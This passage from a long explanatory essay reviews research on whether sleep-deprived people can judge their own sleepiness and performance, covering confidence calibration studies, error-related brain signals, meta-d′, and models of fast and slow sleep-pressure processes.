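It is harder to tell whether the people who felt sleepiest were also the most impaired. The correlations in Dennis and colleagues' study fit a weak positive relationship between feeling and performance better than none, although they report consistency only among the performance tests and among the ratings, not between the two. After the short nights, sleepiness ratings correlated with lapses at 0.27 and with slower responses at 0.39, and the figures after a sleepless night were almost the same. None of these correlations was statistically significant,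 but with about two dozen people, the true value behind a correlation of 0.27 could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. After the sleepless night, people who felt less vigorous were also clearly slower, with a correlation of 0.61.

### What one person's rating can show

A weak correlation between sleepiness ratings and lapses is of little use for judging an individual. If the two correlate at 0.27 across people, ratings account for about 7 per cent of the variance in lapses. Knowing someone's rating would reduce the typical error in estimating their lapses by only about 4 per cent.

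A correction based on group results does not solve this problem, because it fixes the average without changing the differences between people. Suppose an employer learns that people on short sleep understate their impairment by an average of two points, and adds two points to everyone's rating. A resilient worker who felt fine and was fine will now look tired, and will get the same score as a vulnerable worker who felt fine but was missing one signal in five. In the 42.85-hour experiment, a model that included ratings, sleep history, time awake and circadian phase but treated everyone alike accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in reaction times. Allowing for individual differences raised this to 73 per cent.

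A person who feels fine after a week of short nights may be resilient, or may be impaired without feeling it. According to Dennis and colleagues, even moderate sleep loss badly affects about a third of healthy adults, moderately affects another third, and has little or no effect on the rest. If feelings and performance were unrelated, about a third of the people who feel fine would be badly impaired. If the two had a weak positive relationship, that share would be somewhat smaller. Either way, a person who feels fine cannot tell by introspection whether they are resilient or impaired, because both kinds of people feel the same.

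People can find out how sleep loss affects them by taking a test while short of sleep. Because a person's response to sleep loss stays similar for years, the result should remain informative, and someone who reliably understates their impairment could in principle learn by how much. They would need a record of both ratings and scores, from rested days and tired ones, for the same reason that Carla was the better choice in the earlier example. The record would also have to cover the hours at which they will rely on it. The evidence of stability under chronic restriction comes from tests between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and a correction that works at noon could be much too small at 4 a.m.

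## Studies that asked people to judge their performance, not their sleepiness

The Pennsylvania experimenters asked their volunteers how sleepy they felt, but not how well they thought they were performing. On day fourteen, someone sleeping four hours a night could have rated themselves a point sleepier than usual and still known that their reactions had become very poor. Flat sleepiness ratings cannot rule this out, which is the most serious objection to the claim that chronically tired people are unaware of their impairment.

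A defender of the claim can reply that people judge their performance by how sleepy they feel, so their performance estimates would level off too. Some evidence supports this. Van Dongen and others (2004) kept people awake for 36 hours on three occasions and found that self-ratings of performance grouped with sleepiness and mood, not with test results. Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, found that people's sleepiness predicted how they rated their own PVT performance at several points, but not how they rated their arithmetic. But both experiments used total deprivation, during which sleepiness and lapses rise together. They can't show how people would rate their performance in a second week of short nights, when sleepiness has nearly stopped rising but lapses keep increasing.

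In *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on whether people short of sleep can judge their own performance. They left out studies that had only compared sleepiness ratings with test scores, which rules out the Pennsylvania experiment.

### Confidence during days without sleep

Nine years before the Pennsylvania experiment, Baranski et al. (1994) asked sleep-deprived men to judge their own performance. In *On the ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, 16 men did demanding mental work over three days, going without sleep for up to 46 hours. In one task, they added up numbers shown in rapid succession and, after giving each total, rated how sure they were of it.

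Confidence ratings are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Their resolution is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who reports 80 per cent confidence in every sum and gets four in five right has perfect calibration but no resolution, because they can't use their ratings to decide which sums to check again.

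The men's addition got worse as they tired and returned to normal after they slept, but their calibration and resolution did not change. Baranski et al. concluded that people have fairly reliable internal feedback about their performance, even when nobody tells them how they are doing. Many readers later drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2003 results, but Baranski et al. studied men who had not slept at all and who judged each answer moments after giving it.

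Baranski and Pigeau (1997) extended the test to 64 hours awake and added two stimulants. People on a placebo got much worse at a visual judgment task and at mental addition, but sleep loss did not substantially disturb their self-assessment. People on d-amphetamine also judged themselves well. Those on modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after a dose. Modafinil does improve performance during sleep loss, but it raised confidence more than performance. Boardman and colleagues add in their review that self-assessment on the visual task was accurate only up to 54 hours awake, after which people became overconfident.

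The results also depend on the task. In a 2007 experiment by Baranski that the review describes, 64 people stayed awake for 28 hours. They overestimated their general knowledge, judged their performance on a visual comparison task accurately, and underestimated their mental addition when asked afterwards. None of these tendencies changed with sleep loss. An experimenter who had tested only general knowledge, and only after the sleepless night, might have wrongly attributed the overconfidence to tiredness.

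A smaller experiment from 2002 found changes in opposite directions on two tasks. After 40 hours awake, five men underestimated their logical reasoning by more than before, and overestimated their performance at spotting repeated numbers by more than before. The second task tests vigilance, so the result seems worrying for anyone who has to keep watch. But the experiment had only five subjects, and it was a trial of modafinil, the drug that had caused overconfidence five years earlier.

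The 2018 experiment is the most informative about the PVT. Forty adults stayed awake for 66 hours, with the last tests at 60 hours, and then had two nights with eight hours in bed. They estimated their speed on the PVT and their accuracy on subtraction at three levels of difficulty. During the sleep deprivation, they judged their PVT performance accurately. They underestimated their accuracy on subtraction, and did so more as the problems got harder.

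Participants may have estimated their PVT performance accurately partly because the standard test displays their reaction times, and remembering a few dozen numbers from the last ten minutes is easier than sensing one's own slowness.

Boardman and colleagues found that people made the opposite error after the two recovery nights, overestimating how much their PVT performance had improved. Because participants were judging their performance, this result is a better reason to distrust a feeling of recovery than the sleepiness ratings in the other recovery experiments. However, these participants had missed two nights of sleep completely.

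### Short nights and night shifts

Work schedules disturb sleep less drastically, but for longer. In 2003, Dorrian and colleagues published *The Ability to Self-Monitor Performance During a Week of Simulated Night Shifts*. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) cites this paper and an earlier experiment by the same group for the finding that people rate their own performance higher when they feel more alert.

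That finding fits the idea that people estimate performance from sleepiness, but it does not show that the estimates were wrong. Alertness and performance both fall in the small hours, so someone who relied on alertness alone would often be right during a night shift. The method would fail only when the two diverged, as they apparently did for nurses in a 2023 study that Sundelin and colleagues also describe. After a night shift, the nurses were more pessimistic about their reaction times, although their reactions had not slowed much.

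People also seem to notice the effect of a few moderately short nights. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, 52 young adults slept at home as usual for a week, then cut their sleep by two hours a night for three nights. They took a test in which they had to respond to every letter except X. After the short nights, they reported trying harder and doing worse, and they had done worse. But participants knew they had slept less, so anyone who believed that short sleep is harmful could have given the same answers without noticing anything.

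One experiment came closer to the Pennsylvania schedule. Thirteen young men had four hours in bed on each of five nights, while seven others had eight, and all of them did 50 minutes of multitasking each day. The restricted men's ratings of their own performance got worse along with their ratings of sleepiness and mental fatigue. Sundelin and colleagues nevertheless cite this result as a sign that an individual's judgment poorly predicts that individual's impairment. The experiment also stopped after five short nights, by which point most of the rise in the Pennsylvania sleepiness ratings would already have happened. It therefore can't show whether performance ratings would have kept falling through a second week, which the 2003 results also leave open.

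### The review of 28 studies

Boardman and colleagues searched for every study that limited adults' sleep to under six hours or prevented it altogether, then either compared people's judgments of their performance with their results or measured their response to errors. They found 28 studies, of which 20 used total deprivation and eight used restriction. Several of the eight restricted sleep for only one night. One allowed four hours of sleep a night for nine nights, and another allowed five hours for five nights, but participants in these two studies did not estimate their overall performance from day to day.

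Eleven studies examined whether sleep loss changed the accuracy of people's estimates of their own performance. Seven found a change on at least one task, with changes on 14 tasks in total.

| What happened to estimates after sleep loss | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Overestimates became more accurate | 2 |
| Accurate estimates became still more accurate | 1 |
| Accurate estimates became underestimates | 3 |
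| Underestimates grew | 3 |
| Overestimates grew, or accurate estimates became overestimates | 5 |

People therefore became more cautious on nine of the 14 tasks. On six of those nine, the caution made them less accurate, because they had already been right or too pessimistic. On the other five tasks they were overconfident, which is the dangerous error. The table doesn't show a 36 per cent chance of overconfidence, because it leaves out tasks on which nothing changed and some of the 14 came from the same few people. But it is hard to argue from these results that sleep loss generally leads people to overrate themselves.

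Boardman and colleagues offer two explanations for the caution. People may notice that they are doing worse, even if they misjudge by how much, or they may know that they haven't slept and assume they are doing badly. The second explanation requires no self-monitoring. The two are difficult to separate because people kept awake all night almost always know it.

The reviewers also pooled seven of the studies statistically and got a slightly different result. People underestimated their performance whether or not they had slept, but the underestimate was somewhat smaller after sleep loss, mainly on tests of attention. This apparent rise in confidence was only marginally significant (P = 0.07). The pooled studies were also not a fair sample, because none of the studies in which people overestimated themselves after sleep loss reported enough data to be included.

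Six other analyses looked at confidence in particular answers. Sleep loss made no difference in the two that used the calibration method. In others, people who had slept too little were more confident about their wrong answers. One of these was the study with five nights of five hours' sleep, in which 15 men took a memory test. Its result is the review's best support for the popular claim about chronic restriction, but it appeared only as a conference abstract.

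### Why correlations mislead

A correlation between people's judgments and their scores is not a reliable measure of how accurate the judgments are, yet much of this research takes a strong correlation as proof of self-knowledge and a weak one as proof of its absence. If three people score 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 and estimate 8, 9 and 10, the correlation is perfect, but each has overestimated by 3 points. If tiredness then brings all three scores down to about 5 and each person estimates about 5, the correlation could easily be zero because the scores barely differ, even though each estimate is nearly right.

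In the four restriction studies that asked people to rate their performance on a scale, the ratings mostly correlated weakly or not at all with actual performance after a short night. But in all four, as Boardman and colleagues point out, the average rating moved in the right direction. Two of the studies, both of driving, had only ten and twelve participants. With one rating and one score from each of ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant correlation is very weak evidence that people had misjudged their performance. Researchers also often found a significant correlation in rested people and a nonsignificant one in tired people, and concluded that self-monitoring had deteriorated without testing whether the two correlations differed.

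Correlations between confidence and correctness on single answers have a subtler weakness, because they change when people merely become more cautious. The figures below come from a simple model in which a person can sense whether an answer is right equally well on two occasions. Each time, the person answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and says "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. On the second occasion, they need a stronger feeling of being right before they say "sure".

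| | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but sure | Wrong and unsure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caution | 55 | 25 | 6 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Greater caution | 25 | 55 | 1 | 19 | 0.24 |

The correlation falls by a quarter even though only the person's willingness to say "sure" has changed, so a researcher might wrongly report that sleep loss had damaged their insight. The correlation also depends on the number of errors. If the person had kept their ordinary caution but got only 50 questions right, the correlation in this model would have risen to about 0.4, and they would have seemed to know themselves better as they performed worse. Sleep loss tends to change both caution and the number of errors, so a correlation is a particularly poor way to study its effect on insight.

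Boardman and colleagues recommend a measure called meta-d′ instead. It comes from signal detection theory, in which d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of trial apart, regardless of any general leaning toward one answer. To calculate meta-d′, a researcher looks at how often the person was confident when right and when wrong, then works out what d′ an ideal judge of their own answers would have needed to produce that pattern. A person whose d′ and meta-d′ are both 2 makes full use of the information behind their answers when rating their confidence, while someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 uses only half as much. Because meta-d′ is compared with the person's own d′, the ratio between the two should not change just because the person scores worse or is reluctant to say "sure". None of the 28 studies had controlled for bias and performance in this way.

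Meta-d′ requires a task with right and wrong answers and a confidence rating after each answer. The PVT has only fast and slow responses, so meta-d′ could not be applied directly to the lapses on which the 2003 finding depends. Meta-d′ is also designed to exclude bias, which is often what an employer most needs to know about. A worker who is excellent at telling which of their answers are likely to be wrong will have a good meta-d′ even if they say "I'm fine" every time, which gives the employer no warning. Where confidence ratings after every trial are impractical, Boardman and colleagues suggest asking for one overall estimate in the same units as the score. For the PVT, that could mean asking people how many of the last hundred signals they missed and comparing their estimate with the actual number.

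### What the brain does after a mistake

In other studies, researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp just after people pressed the wrong button. In most of these studies, people had to hold back a tempting response. The signal from a single mistake is too faint to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers average the recordings from many mistakes.

The first signal in the average is the error-related negativity (ERN), a dip in voltage toward the front of the head. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* puts it at 50 to 100 milliseconds after the mistake and traces it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The second is the error positivity (Pe), a rise in voltage further back, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake. Researchers long believed that the ERN followed every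 mistake, while the Pe appeared only when the person noticed it. *Error awareness and the insula* describes later experiments that make this division less clear, because people were less likely to notice a mistake when the ERN was smaller, though the Pe is still more closely linked to awareness.

Sleep loss weakens both signals on average. In the studies that Boardman and colleagues reviewed, the ERN was smaller after sleep loss in six of ten and the Pe in five of nine, and both effects were clear when the reviewers pooled seven studies. A more recent review, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, also finds good evidence for a weaker ERN but more varied results for the Pe. In one experiment it describes, the ERN shrank in rested people as their errors accumulated, as though they were getting used to making mistakes, but it often did not shrink in people who had gone without sleep.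 Everyday short sleep may also have an effect. In *The relationship between naturalistic sleep variation*, 60 students wore activity monitors for a week, and those who averaged under seven hours a night showed less efficient error monitoring. But the students chose their own hours, so the shorter sleepers may have differed from the longer sleepers in other ways.

A smaller Pe does not prove that people noticed fewer mistakes, because none of the studies in the 2021 review asked them to signal the mistakes they noticed. The Pe is averaged over many trials, so it can also shrink when its timing varies. If a person becomes aware of every mistake after 300 milliseconds, the individual signals line up and their average has a tall peak. If awareness comes after 300 milliseconds on some trials and 500 on others, the average is lower and wider, even though the person noticed every mistake and each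 signal was full-sized. This is plausible because tired people's timing is more variable in almost everything they do. They may also notice their mistakes but care little about them. Murphy and colleagues raised this possibility in the subtitle of their 2006 paper, "I know what I am doing, but do I care?", which found that 20 hours awake reduced the Pe in 17 women without changing the ERN.

Some further evidence comes from two reviewed studies that let people correct their own mistakes. In both, people corrected fewer mistakes after a sleepless night. In one, the Pe had not changed, which suggests that it can stay the same when awareness drops, as well as fall when awareness has not dropped.

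### Noticing mistakes after short nights

In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) recorded both brain signals while people did the Error Awareness Task and reported each mistake they noticed. They describe this as the first such work on sleep loss. *Sleep Deprivation in Young and Healthy Subjects* describes the version of the task used in another experiment. The names of colours appear one at a time, every second and a half, and people press a button for each unless the word repeats the previous one or doesn't match the colour of its letters. If they press when they should have held back and realize it, they press a second button.

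Fourteen people did the task after a night without sleep, and 27 did it after restricted sleep, which lasted three nights according to Sundelin and colleagues. The night without sleep did not change how many mistakes people noticed, or the size of two brain responses to errors, the error-related negativity (ERN) and the error positivity (Pe). After restricted sleep, people noticed fewer of their mistakes, took longer to notice them, and had a smaller Pe.

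This is the most direct evidence that short nights impair a form of self-assessment. It also suggests how people could underestimate a decline while honestly reporting what they have seen. Take someone who makes 20 mistakes when rested and notices 16 of them. After several short nights they make 30 and notice 18. Their real mistakes have gone up by half, but the mistakes they know about have gone up by only an eighth, and they will reasonably say that they are doing a little worse than usual. (The numbers are invented; what the experiment supports is the drop in the proportion noticed.)

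The contrast with total deprivation is much less secure. When each person is compared with their own rested performance, a sample of 14 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, while a sample of 27 has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.55. A moderate loss of awareness could therefore have gone undetected in the smaller group. That group also showed no change in brain signals, which conflicts with the pooled results of earlier studies, most of which had used total deprivation. Boardman's 2022 thesis reported the same contrast, but it is not additional evidence because the paper appears to present the same two studies.

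If the contrast is real, one reason may be that people expect to make mistakes and watch for them after a night without sleep, but not after a few hours of sleep. Having to press a second button to signal mistakes may also make people attend to them more closely, as Boardman and colleagues warned in their earlier review. But the restricted group had the same button and still missed more of its mistakes, so people could be even less aware of their mistakes in ordinary work, where they don't have to signal them.

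The smaller Pe is consistent with the button presses but may be only another measurement of the same thing. If people noticed fewer mistakes, and noticed them later and at less regular times, the average signal would shrink for those reasons alone. Three nights is also a short time, and it is unknown whether awareness would keep falling during a second week or level off as sleepiness does.

### When rested people are hardly better

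In the largest of these experiments, Sundelin and colleagues randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to stay awake for one night in the laboratory or sleep normally at home. The next day, at about 8 a.m., 12.30 p.m. and 4.30 p.m., participants took five short tests on a smartphone. These covered simple reactions, mental addition, memory for words, memory for the order in which squares flashed on a grid, and the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and ignore what the word says. After each test, they answered the question "How did you perform on the test?" on a scale from 1 (very poorly) to 9 (very well).

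A rating of 7 does not correspond to any particular score, so the experimenters could not say whether a given rating was too high. They counted a rating as correct if someone whose score was in the better half gave a rating in the upper half, or if someone whose score was in the worse half gave a rating in the lower half. Guessing would be right about half the time.

People who had missed a night's sleep judged their performance correctly 55 per cent of the time, and rested people 59 per cent. The results were almost the same whether the experimenters compared people with everyone or only with others in the same group. The experimenters had decided that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they put the probability of a gap that large at less than 1 per cent.

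This is weaker evidence than it seems that a sleepless night leaves self-assessment intact, because the rested group scored only nine points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even if sleep deprivation had destroyed people's self-knowledge completely, the gap would have been nine points, and a gap of ten would have required them to do worse than guessing. Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge this possible floor effect. With a threshold of five points, they put the probability of a meaningful gap at 21 per cent.

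The separate tests make the floor visible. The table gives the range in which the true percentage of correct ratings probably lies.

| Test | Rested | After a sleepless night |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for words | 63–73% | 57–67% |
| Memory for order of squares | 62–73% | 54–64% |
| Mental addition | 51–62% | 52–63% |
| Stroop | 46–57% | 45–56% |
| Simple reactions | 44–55% | 41–52% |

Rested people judged their performance fairly well on the two memory tests, and the sleep-deprived group judged theirs less accurately, by roughly six and nine points. On simple reactions and the Stroop test, neither group's judgements could be distinguished from guessing, so averaging all five tests dilutes any loss of accuracy. For the memory of squares, the probability of a ten-point gap was 39 per cent. These comparisons were exploratory, and two tests out of five could differ by chance, but they are a reason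 not to read the overall result as showing that sleep loss had no effect on self-assessment. The poor judgements on simple reactions are also a problem for any plan to ask people about their own alertness, because that test is the closest of the five to the PVT.

The scoring was also harsh because it compared each person with others whose scores they had never seen. Carla, in the earlier example, always rates herself two points too high but lowers her estimate by the right amount when she is tired. On a tired day, this experiment could have put her in the worse half for performance but the better half for self-rating, and counted her as wrong. Only testing the same people both rested and tired would have shown that she had noticed the change. Sundelin and colleagues agree that such a design would be better.

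As a group, the sleepless participants rated their performance lower than the rested group did, with only 51 per cent of their ratings at or above the overall middle rating, against 68 per cent. They also rated themselves lower on the Stroop test, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found no impairment on it. This suggests that people mark themselves down because they feel tired, find the task hard work, or expect a sleepless night to do harm. Ratings based on such general cues will be about right on average across people and tests, but a poor guide to how one person did on one test. Sundelin and colleagues advise against relying on overall ratings of this kind at work. The advice also applies to people who have slept well, since the rested group was hardly better at judging its own performance.

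These findings cannot be applied directly to weeks of short sleep. After a sleepless night, people know that they have not slept, feel much sleepier than usual (typically 7 or 8 on the nine-point scale in this experiment, against 3 to 5 for the rested group), and perform worse. Someone who judged their performance purely by how tired they felt would be right to lower their estimate. In the second week of four-hour nights, someone who judged this way would give nearly the same estimate every day while their lapses increased. To find out whether people make this mistake, an experimenter would have to repeat the two-week Pennsylvania experiment, hide the reaction times from the volunteers, and ask them each day how many signals they thought they had missed.

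## Why ratings level off while performance keeps falling

Researchers have proposed several possible reasons why sleepiness ratings level off within days while lapses keep increasing, but have not established which is right. A good explanation also has to account for why people who did not sleep at all in the Pennsylvania experiment felt increasingly sleepy for three days, and why ratings often return to normal before lapses do after a run of short nights. More than one explanation could be correct, because some concern how sleepy people feel and others concern how well they can judge their performance.

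### A shifting idea of normal

After a week of short nights, people may compare themselves with the past few days instead of with a rested day. Someone who feels as bad on day ten as on day nine would then report no change. Goel, Basner and colleagues (2013), in *Circadian Rhythms, Sleep Deprivation, and Human Performance*, note that self-ratings of sleepiness are relative and that people use the range of a scale differently, so such a shift is possible. The idea that it happens during sleep restriction is conjecture.

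A study of women sleeping at home is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. In *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness*, Åkerstedt, Schwarz and colleagues (2022) recorded one night's sleep in the homes of 400 women. The women rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale seven times the next day. Those who had slept less than six hours (5.3 on average) did not differ significantly in sleepiness from those who had slept seven to eight hours (7.7 on average). Perhaps the short sleepers no longer remembered what being rested felt like. But they were 13 years older on average, and some may have needed less sleep.

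A shifting reference point is harder to reconcile with the ratings of the sleepless group in Pennsylvania. In the restricted groups, about half of the fortnight's rise in the Stanford rating came on the first day, so the reference point would have to shift within a day or two. If the sleepless group's reference point shifted that fast while their true sleepiness rose steadily, more than half of the three-day rise in their ratings should have come on the first day. In the fitted curve, that share is about 40 per cent, close to the third that a straight line would give. People who stay awake for three days may experience them as one long day and keep their original reference point, but that is a further conjecture.

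Ratings may level off because people lose their memory of being rested as a reference point. An experimenter could test this by asking people in their second week of short nights how sleepy they felt before the short nights began. If they remembered accurately, a lost reference point would be a poor explanation for their flat ratings.

### Separate brain processes

Feeling sleepy and failing to respond may depend on different brain processes, one of which levels off while the other keeps getting worse. Most of the evidence comes from electrodes on the scalp. *Dissociation of Subjective and Objective Alertness During Prolonged Wakefulness* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier research in which sleepier ratings went with weaker alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second). Poor performance went with stronger delta waves, and reaction time was also related to the much faster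 gamma waves.

In other recordings, some of the same brain activity tracked both sleepiness and performance. *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention* compared 22 people after normal and restricted sleep. Those whose alpha activity fell most tended to slow most (a correlation of −0.49) and to become sleepiest (−0.51), so alpha tracked performance about as closely as it tracked sleepiness. More delta activity went with slower reactions, but the correlation of 0.42 was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.057). In *The alerting effect of the wake maintenance zone*, which kept people awake for 40 hours, stronger activity at 4 to 5 cycles a second went with both sleepier ratings and worse performance on most tests.

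Alpha is also hard to interpret as a marker of sleepiness. In *Sleep restriction and age effects on waking alpha EEG activity in adolescents*, cutting time in bed from ten hours to seven weakened alpha waves, but this went with a rise of only a quarter of a point on the Karolinska scale. In *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees*, alpha was stronger during the PVT when the trainees averaged 5.4 hours of sleep instead of 7.4. The two results may not conflict, because the adolescents had their eyes closed, and drowsiness tends to weaken alpha when the eyes are closed and strengthen it when they are open. The trainees also had a heavier workload in the weeks when they slept less.

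The weak correlation between changes in sleepiness ratings and changes in lapses gives some support to the idea that separate processes produce them. *Functional Polymorphisms in Dopaminergic Genes Modulate Neurobehavioral and Neurophysiological Consequences* tested 64 people 14 times during 40 hours awake. People whose sleepiness rose more also tended to have a larger increase in lapses. The paper calls this a tight association, but the two changes shared only about 11 per cent of their variance.

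Hao and colleagues kept 38 people awake for a night and tested them every two hours. Average lapses rose from 5.2 at midnight to 7.1 at 2 a.m., 11.8 at 4 a.m. and 20.2 at 6 a.m., and reactions slowed far more steeply after 4 a.m. than before. The rate at which sleepiness ratings rose did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that people had not perceived the steep decline. But the average rating rose by 1.05 points in the last two hours, twice as much as in the two hours before, to 8.1 on a scale that stops at 9. The ratings may have been rising with the lapses but limited by the top of the scale.

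These brain recordings all cover too short a time to explain a gap that develops over two weeks. In the Pennsylvania experiment, deep-sleep activity levelled off much as the ratings did, but the researchers found no brain signal that kept rising with the lapses. Such a signal would strengthen the case that ratings and lapses reflect separate processes. It would be weaker if naps, light and stimulants always changed both in the same proportion.

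### A set point that drifts

The most fully developed explanation combines a fast process with a slow one. In the standard model, sleep need rises toward a fixed upper limit while a person is awake and falls toward a fixed lower limit during sleep. Van Dongen (2008), in *Individualized Biomathematical Modeling of Fatigue and Performance*, traces the model's main failure to these fixed limits, which make impairment settle within a few days on any regular schedule. McCauley, Kalachev and colleagues (2009), in *A new mathematical model for the homeostatic effects of sleep loss*, published a version in which the limits move. Leaving out the body clock, the equation for waking hours amounts to

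change in *p* per hour = *a* × (*b* × *u* − *p*),

where *p* is impairment, *u* is a slowly changing quantity, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *u* stayed the same, *p* would climb toward *b* × *u* and stop there. But *u* grows during waking hours and shrinks during sleep, and on short nights it doesn't shrink enough. The level toward which *p* is climbing, its set point, therefore rises from day to day. After one sleepless night, *p* is high but *u* has barely moved, so recovery is quick. After two weeks of short nights *u* is high as well, and it takes many nights to come down.

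In Van Dongen's fit to the Pennsylvania lapses, *u* grows by roughly 0.74 per cent per waking hour and shrinks by roughly 4 per cent per hour of sleep. An hour of sleep therefore offsets a little over five hours awake, and the two balance at 3.8 hours of sleep a day, counting time in bed as sleep. Impairment escalates when people sleep less than this, and takes weeks to settle when they sleep more.

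This helps reconcile the two 2003 experiments. Someone sleeping five or six hours a night would get worse throughout a two-week study but plateau later, while the Walter Reed three-hour group would keep deteriorating. With only a change of scale, the model accounted for 72.2 per cent of the variation in the Walter Reed lapses, about as much as in the Pennsylvania data used to build it. The standard model accounted for 22.6 per cent of the variation in the Pennsylvania data.

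The new model predicts fewer lapses than the Pennsylvania six-hour group had. Van Dongen attributes this to a few outliers who raised the average. If that is right, the best-known result about six-hour nights depends heavily on a few of the 13 people in the group.

Van Dongen also used the model to predict that a single ten-hour night between two runs of four-hour nights would help only briefly. Preliminary data already supported this prediction, and the full two-round experiment later confirmed it. *Dynamic circadian modulation in a biomathematical model for the effects of sleep* describes the underlying idea as a change in people's sensitivity to sleep loss based on their previous sleep.

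Early versions of the model predicted only lapses. *Fatigue risk management based on self-reported fatigue* (McCauley et al., 2021) extended it to Karolinska sleepiness ratings by re-estimating four parameters, and it then predicted ratings accurately in a second set of experiments. *The dynamics of neurobehavioral impairment and recovery sleep* (McCauley et al., 2024) let the fast process influence the slow one, which improved the predictions for recovery. In this version, predicted lapses rise almost linearly over a run of short nights, while predicted sleepiness levels off after a few days, as in the data. However, the researchers fitted the sleepiness parameters to people's ratings, so the model describes the gap between ratings and performance but does not explain it.

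The model can explain the gap if we also assume that the feeling of sleepiness depends mainly on the fast process, while lapses depend on both. This is conjecture, but it fits much of the evidence. During total deprivation the fast process dominates, so ratings and lapses rise together. Over a run of short nights the fast process soon settles, so ratings level off, but lapses keep increasing because the slow process hasn't settled. After one or two good nights only the fast process has recovered, which McCauley and colleagues suggest can give people "a false sense of readiness to perform". The assumption would also explain why people in the *Banking sleep* experiment who had slept longer beforehand were less impaired by three-hour nights but felt just as sleepy. Bermudez and colleagues likewise found in their forced desynchrony data that the same low alertness rating went with much slower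 reactions in people who had been short of sleep for weeks.

The 2010 recovery experiment fits this explanation less well, because people still felt sleepier than usual after ten hours in bed. A longer experiment would provide stronger evidence against it if ratings levelled off and then began to rise again in the third or fourth week, since that would suggest that the feeling of sleepiness also has a slow component.

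### Adenosine and its receptors

Adenosine, a by-product of the brain's energy use, may provide the chemical basis for the two processes. It builds up during waking and promotes sleepiness by binding to receptors on brain cells. Extended sleep loss increases the number of one type, the A1 receptor. McCauley and colleagues therefore suggest that the fast process reflects adenosine and the slow one reflects the number of receptors, though they acknowledge that other processes, such as the clearance of waste from the brain, could produce similar patterns.

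Phillips, Klerman and Butler (2017) built a model from this chemistry in *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance*. Adenosine rises and falls over hours. Cells adjust to keep a constant share of their A1 receptors occupied, so when adenosine stays high for days, they make more receptors. This adjustment has a time constant of 291 hours, or about 12 days. The added receptors give adenosine more places to act, so impairment grows.

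Phillips and colleagues estimated the speed of the adjustment from an experiment without sleep restriction, in which 16 people spent 14 hours a night in bed for four weeks. The participants slept an average of 10.3 hours on the first three nights and 8.2 hours by the last week, as if they were slowly making up for earlier lost sleep. The model fit the Pennsylvania data on lapses nearly as well as McCauley and colleagues' 2009 model did (adjusted R² of 0.66 versus 0.70).

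This is evidence for a slow process, but it doesn't explain why people fail to feel it. Phillips and colleagues fitted their model to lapses and sleep times, not to sleepiness ratings. In the model, the number of occupied A1 receptors drives both sleep and lapses. If people felt sleepy in proportion to that number, their ratings would keep rising along with their lapses. For adenosine to explain the gap, the feeling of sleepiness would have to depend on something that the extra A1 receptors don't affect. Another adenosine receptor, A2A, is a conceivable candidate, since Phillips and colleagues considered an increase convincingly demonstrated only for A1 receptors. But that is speculation, and testing it would require measuring both receptor types alongside daily ratings.

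### Mistakes that go unnoticed

People may also have less evidence for judging their performance, since Boardman and colleagues found that they noticed fewer of their mistakes after three nights of restricted sleep. The share they noticed would have to keep falling for their estimates to level off while their mistakes kept increasing. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* raises that possibility, but its participants also had only three nights of short sleep.

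Poor error awareness could distort people's estimates of their performance, but it explains flat sleepiness ratings less well, because people can feel sleepy without noticing any mistakes. The Pennsylvania volunteers' ratings also levelled off even though the screen showed them every reaction time. If people on two weeks of short nights kept noticing the same share of their mistakes but increasingly underestimated how many they made, poor error awareness could not be the cause.

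### The setting in which people rate themselves

Bright light, noise, conversation, movement, food, stress and caffeine can change how sleepy a person feels when giving a rating. Goel and colleagues call this masking. A person who has just walked down a corridor chatting to a technician may feel fairly alert, then sit alone for ten minutes waiting for a counter to appear. Once people start losing sleep, they report feeling less alert after a test than before it, at least at some times of day. A rating taken before the test therefore misses some of the sleepiness that the test brings out.

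Experimenters can remove most of these influences by keeping people awake in bed in dim light. Goel and colleagues show results from five people who stayed awake this way for 36 hours. Their sleepiness and performance followed much the same daily course, and both were worst a few hours after body temperature reached its lowest point. But these people were again totally deprived of sleep, a condition in which ratings and performance tend to change together anyway.

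Masking can explain low ratings more easily than it can explain why they stop rising. If being in a laboratory lowered every sleepiness rating by one point, the curve would be lower but have the same shape. The sleepless group in Pennsylvania also lived in a laboratory with other people around, and its ratings kept climbing. To explain the plateau, masking would have to grow over the fortnight or hide the effects of short nights better than those of sleepless ones, and there is no clear reason why it should. Experimenters could test this by having people rate themselves after several quiet minutes in a dim room. If those ratings also levelled off, masking would not be the main cause.

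### Feedback, a rested comparison and training

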